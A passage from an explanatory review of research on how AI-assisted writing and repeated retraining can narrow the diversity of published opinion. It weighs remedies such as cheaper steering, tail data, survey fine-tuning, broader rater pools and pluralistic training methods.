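For example, suppose earlier rounds have narrowed the model's standard deviation to 0.01. By the bell-curve formulas, a signal precise enough to move the output 80% of the way to a user's preference then takes effort equivalent to a fidelity error of about 5.3. A journalist whose preference is at 2 has an error of only 4 if she accepts the default, so steering isn't worth the effort. A journalist at 10 would have an error of 100, and the same signal reduces it to about 4, so she keeps steering. Steering therefore eventually stops if nobody is further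 out than 2, but continues if there is always somebody further out.

When people's views follow a bell curve, no view is the furthest out, so the texts can't become identical in finite time. Their variance could still shrink towards zero, because almost nobody is at 10. Castro and colleagues believe that it does, but this is unproved. Simulations can't show whether it happens, because a computer has to cut off the tails of the curve, which leaves a limited range of views, and collapse is certain for any population with a limited range.

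Any real population has a most unusual member, but this doesn't make collapse inevitable in practice. The theorem doesn't give the number of rounds collapse takes, and that number could be far larger than the number of models anyone will train.

### Users who can write alone

If writing without the model takes a finite amount of effort, Γ, the variance of the texts never falls below some positive minimum. Suppose Γ is 1 and the model is so narrow that it gives everyone the same article. Everyone more than 1 from the centre then writes alone. In a bell-curve population, that is about 32% of people, and the variance of all published texts is about 0.80. This is higher than the 0.53 in the worked example, where everyone uses an accurate model.

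The next model learns from these more varied texts and becomes useful to unusual writers again. When they return to it, variety starts to fall. In Castro and colleagues' simulations, the variance therefore moves in cycles.

This protection depends on people keeping the ability to write alone. If unusual writers lose that skill, working without the model becomes harder for them, and fewer of their own texts reach the next model. The protection also depends on developers collecting those texts, because leaving some out would speed up the loss of variety.

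The theorems about the loop start from an unbiased model, so they don't show what happens to a directional bias. The worked example suggests the bias would shrink at first, because a bias of 0.5 moved the average published text by only 0.19, and the next model would learn from those texts. In practice, raters and guidelines could add the bias back in each generation.

### Research on model collapse

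There is a larger literature on model collapse, the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier ones, but it usually leaves out users and their choices. In the simplest case, a researcher fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from that curve, fits another curve to the new data, and repeats. The spread shrinks towards zero, and the average drifts from its true value because every sample is slightly off. Repetition can therefore produce both a narrowing bias and a directional one.

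*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirms that performance deteriorates when each generation's output replaces the human data. When the researchers instead added each generation's output to the original human data, the models did not collapse. This held for several model sizes and architectures.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It finds that collapse generally persists when human and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement comes from how collapse is defined, and *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in a review of 28 papers. Keeping the human data can stop errors from growing without limit but still leave a model worse than one trained only on human text. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse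 even as the human share of the data vanishes, but without those assumptions they can collapse arbitrarily quickly.

Most of these results measure average error, which can stay low even when a model loses the rarest 1% of opinions. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on accumulating data to avoid catastrophic failure but still lose some of the tails of the distribution. They noted that nobody had tested how accumulation affects diversity.

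Two experiments suggest that such losses could go unnoticed. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained models repeatedly on synthetic text and measured an occupational gender gap using short biographies. The gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 with human-written text but reached 14 to 20 with synthetic text, depending on the method. It generally grew before scores on a test of general knowledge fell significantly. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) retrained small models on political tweets. The share of politically neutral tweets rose over the generations, but the tweets were still about politics. This is the kind of narrowing expected from the retraining loop, although no users chose or edited the tweets.

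### How closely real training resembles the loop

Castro and colleagues describe a loop in which each round replaces the model's whole picture of the public. Real developers keep their old data, and the leading companies already hold large amounts of text from before chatbots, so complete collapse is unlikely. In one simple mathematical model that Schaeffer and colleagues examine, collapse would take trillions of generations at the current scale of training data.

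The proportion of human-written text in the training data matters as well as the amount. If a tenth of each training set is a random sample of texts that people wrote without AI help, the variance of the whole set can't fall below a tenth of the variance of preferences. If that proportion keeps shrinking, so does this minimum. About half of new English-language web articles are now mainly AI-generated, so training on recent text already means training partly on model output. Older human text can't make up for this on new issues, because it contains no opinions about events that happened after it was written.

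The loop also leaves out training on human feedback, which can narrow a model's output within a single generation, so current models' narrow answers are not evidence that a spiral has begun. A gradual loss of rare views is a more realistic concern than every text becoming the same.

Having many different models could slow that loss. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that a varied set of models helps prevent a continuous narrowing of ideas. But this works only if the models differ, and the ones Röttger and colleagues compared took nearly identical stances.

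### Cheaper steering

Custom instructions, stored preferences and voice input make it easier for people to tell a model what they want, which lowers the steering cost, λ, in the formal model. The table shows the effect of halving λ in the worked example, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who accept the default | 61% | 54% |
| Variance of published texts | 0.53 | 0.69 |
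| Loss for a user at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss for a user at 2 | 1.12 | 0.69 |

Making a model easier to steer helps the people who steer it, especially those with unusual views. It also limits the effect of the model's lean on published texts and, unlike most other remedies, doesn't require anyone to measure that lean first.

Castro and colleagues prove that if λ, the effort of steering, falls quickly enough across generations of models, the variance of texts can return to that of preferences. If λ falls too slowly and preferences are limited in range, all texts can become identical before steering becomes easy. After that, users' signals no longer change the model's output, so later reductions in λ have no effect. In further simulations, variety declined more slowly when steering took less effort for people with unusual preferences.

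No experiment has yet tested these predictions by making steering easier for one group of writers and comparing their articles with another group's. The closest evidence comes from the personalized agent in *The Basic B*** Effect*, but that agent chose existing pages, so we can infer little from it about whether a journalist would get a better draft.

### Human text from the tails

Developers can also add human text to each training set. Castro and colleagues simulated this and found that the choice of text mattered far more than the amount.

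| Human text added in each round | Variance of users' texts in the long run | Texts identical to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the population, from the extreme tails | 0.57 | about 60% |
| 50% of the population, from around the mean | 0.05 | about 80% |

The 1% comes from people more than about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, on both sides. Because their texts are so unusual, they directly contribute about 0.08 to the variance of the training data, similar to the 0.07 from the middle 50%. The large difference in the results must therefore come from how users respond. A model trained on texts from the extremes gives more weight to unusual requests because its training data make such requests plausible. Steering then becomes worthwhile for more people, and their varied texts help train the next model. Text from the middle mostly repeats the model's default output.

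This remedy mainly helps people with unusual views, including some who are far from extreme. It does little for a journalist who accepts the default anyway.

The right texts were easy to find in the simulation because each person had one preference on one scale. A real developer would have to decide which of many kinds of unusual text to look for. The restrained headline and the sympathetic account of the marchers might be rare in different groups of articles. Castro and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that real tail data restores a model's performance only if it covers the part of the tail that was lost. Adding rare texts from only one side would bias the model toward that side.

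### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Training a model on survey data can bring its answers much closer to the public's. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) describes a two-stage method. The first stage adjusts the model's probabilities on the answer options to match a small survey sample, group by group. Estimates for groups with few respondents are unreliable, so the second stage also uses data from larger groups. If rural and urban people differ in a similar way at every age, the model can learn that difference from all age groups together and apply it to a group with few respondents.

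They tested this on 20 questions from each of five surveys from Europe, China and the rest of the world. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the full survey's answers, where lower is better.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without fine-tuning | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| Earlier fine-tuning method | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

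The small survey sample used for training was only 0.135 from the full results, so fine-tuning has to get closer than that to be worth doing. The earlier method barely did so on the Qwen models and failed to on Llama. The new method reached a given accuracy with 53 to 69% less real survey data. It also improved predictions for questions and populations not in the training data.

These are good results for predicting survey answers, but they don't show that the same training would change an article about a demonstration, because the models were given a person's background and only had to choose a numbered answer.

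Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) show that correcting a model for one group can make it worse for another. They asked models to rate, from 1 to 10, how important God is in the lives of 63 types of people from China, Slovakia and the United States. They then fine-tuned two models, each on the five types it represented worst, using answers to questions about other subjects so that the models couldn't memorise the right answers about religion.

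For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, the five training targets were all American. Training reduced the model's distance from their real answers in all five cases, by 16.8% on average. The distance also fell by 10.4% for Slovaks, but it rose by 50.2% for Chinese people. That percentage makes the increase look larger than it was, because the distance for Chinese people started low (0.173, compared with 0.288 for Americans). Still, the five worst-represented types were all American before the training and all older Chinese people afterwards.

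Czolgowski and Iyasele interpret Bielik's improvement as cultural knowledge carrying over from other subjects. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the training raised its answers for everyone. This would move them closer to those of religious Americans and Slovaks and further from those of largely secular Chinese people. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-4B didn't benefit. Its distance from the five Chinese targets rose by 13.9%, though this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

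On average, neither model changed significantly for people outside the training targets, because improvements for some groups offset losses for others. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Wu and Bodhwani give an extreme hypothetical case in which two groups are equally large, and 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two percentages matches the whole population perfectly while misrepresenting both groups. Anyone who fine-tunes a model to match a population should therefore check each group separately.

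### Using what models already know about opinion

Models can often describe the spread of opinion more accurately than their own answers reflect it. *Speak vs. Know* tries taking a weighted average of the percentages a model states and the probabilities it assigns to its answers. It sets the weight so that the model's most likely answer usually remains the most likely in the combined distribution.

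Across six models and three sets of questions, the combined distribution had the same top answer as the model 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. However, it matched human opinion slightly less well, with the total variation distance rising from 28.8% to 33.8%. The combined distribution is useful for simulating a survey, but by design it mostly keeps the model's top answer, so a user who receives only that answer would still get the same lean.

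Jahanparast and colleagues changed a model's internal features, which could affect the output users receive. Their probing method matched human answers about as well as fine-tuning did, with nearly 300 times less computing. This could make it cheaper to serve groups with little survey data, but the evidence comes from opinion questions, not full articles.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to draw out this knowledge without human answers. Its hypothesis is that a pretrained model already contains distinct value profiles for different populations. The method looks for the set of answers that fits together best for a given persona. The most coherent answers may describe a stereotype, though, since many people hold views that don't fit together neatly.

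### Broader rater pools

Changing who rates a model's outputs changes what the model learns, although the effects measured so far are modest. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses that several people had judged.

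The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on the ratings of different groups. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 percentage points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points. Neither result shows whether the political views expressed in the models' output changed.

Adding raters doesn't help if the outputs they compare are too similar. If both drafts of the story say "riot", a rater who wants "protest" can't show that by choosing between them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) makes this argument about standard methods of collecting preferences. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, it found much less variation in preferences among 21 leading models than among 15,000 people in five countries. It proposes generating more varied outputs for people to compare,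 and provides a new dataset built for this purpose. A developer who wants to represent more views should therefore vary the drafts as well as broaden the rater pool.

### Training that keeps disagreement

Ali and colleagues also compared several methods of handling disagreement between raters. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

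| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked 53% better than using only the majority rating, which the researchers present as evidence for preserving disagreement. But averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all, even though it also reduces the raters' views to a single number. The result is better evidence against discarding minority ratings than against averaging. The researchers also measured only toxicity, and they set the temperature to 0, so each model gave the same response to a given prompt every time. The test therefore couldn't show whether a model had learned to express more than one view.

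Some training methods keep groups separate and try to improve results for the worst-served group. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diversity can end up selecting a single answer. In the earlier example of the three story drafts, a method that protects the worst-served group might always choose the balanced draft, which only ten of the 100 raters ranked first.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains models more directly for variety, using tasks that call for a range of answers instead of one correct answer. It finds that current training after pretraining can make models worse at covering the possible answers, matching the distribution of human answers and adapting to examples in a prompt. The new method improved all three. It also matched human answers better than the pretrained models did, which its developers believe is a first. This suggests that developers don't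 have to give up variety to get a model that follows instructions. The method should help users who give the model examples of their own writing, but users who take the first draft may just get a more random one.

More variety isn't always an improvement. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can produce many different answers without covering the views people hold. If nearly everyone in a population agrees, a narrow set of answers is correct. Tests of a training method should therefore compare the model's output with human answers as well as measure its variety.

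### When remedies conflict

Correcting a lean can narrow the range of a model's output. Suppose a developer corrects model A, from the invented table of 100 journalists, by removing its drafts at +2 and +3. The average falls from +1 to +0.43, but the variance also falls, from 1.2 to 0.53. The ten journalists at +2 lose the drafts that suited them, and those at −2 still have none. Adding drafts on the marchers' side would correct the lean without taking any away.

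Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained their models on each group's most common answer, so the training data left out disagreement within groups. A model trained on such data could answer like the typical member of every group and still misrepresent a large minority in each. Training on the full distribution of answers, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

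Widening the range has risks, because the rarest texts include false claims, threats and instructions for causing harm. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, proposes an "objective floor" of requirements that every model must meet. Developers would represent different views only above that floor. The paper accepts that this rules out many preferences people really have. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* says developers should be able to represent all preferences, but it also doesn't recommend that models adapt to every one.

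Ali and colleagues argue that including more perspectives improved safety in their experiment, so developers don't have to choose between the two. Their result shows that a wider range of raters' judgements can help a model avoid toxic text, but the tail-data remedy would require a wider range of outputs to be safe, which they didn't show.

How a developer filters out harmful content also affects the gap. A filter can reject false medical claims without removing unusual political opinions, but one that rejects whatever is rare, or whatever a classifier labels extreme, would remove many of those opinions too. Castro and colleagues warn that cutting off the tails of the distribution in this way could push the retraining loop towards collapse, because it removes the preferences of the people who would otherwise keep the texts varied.
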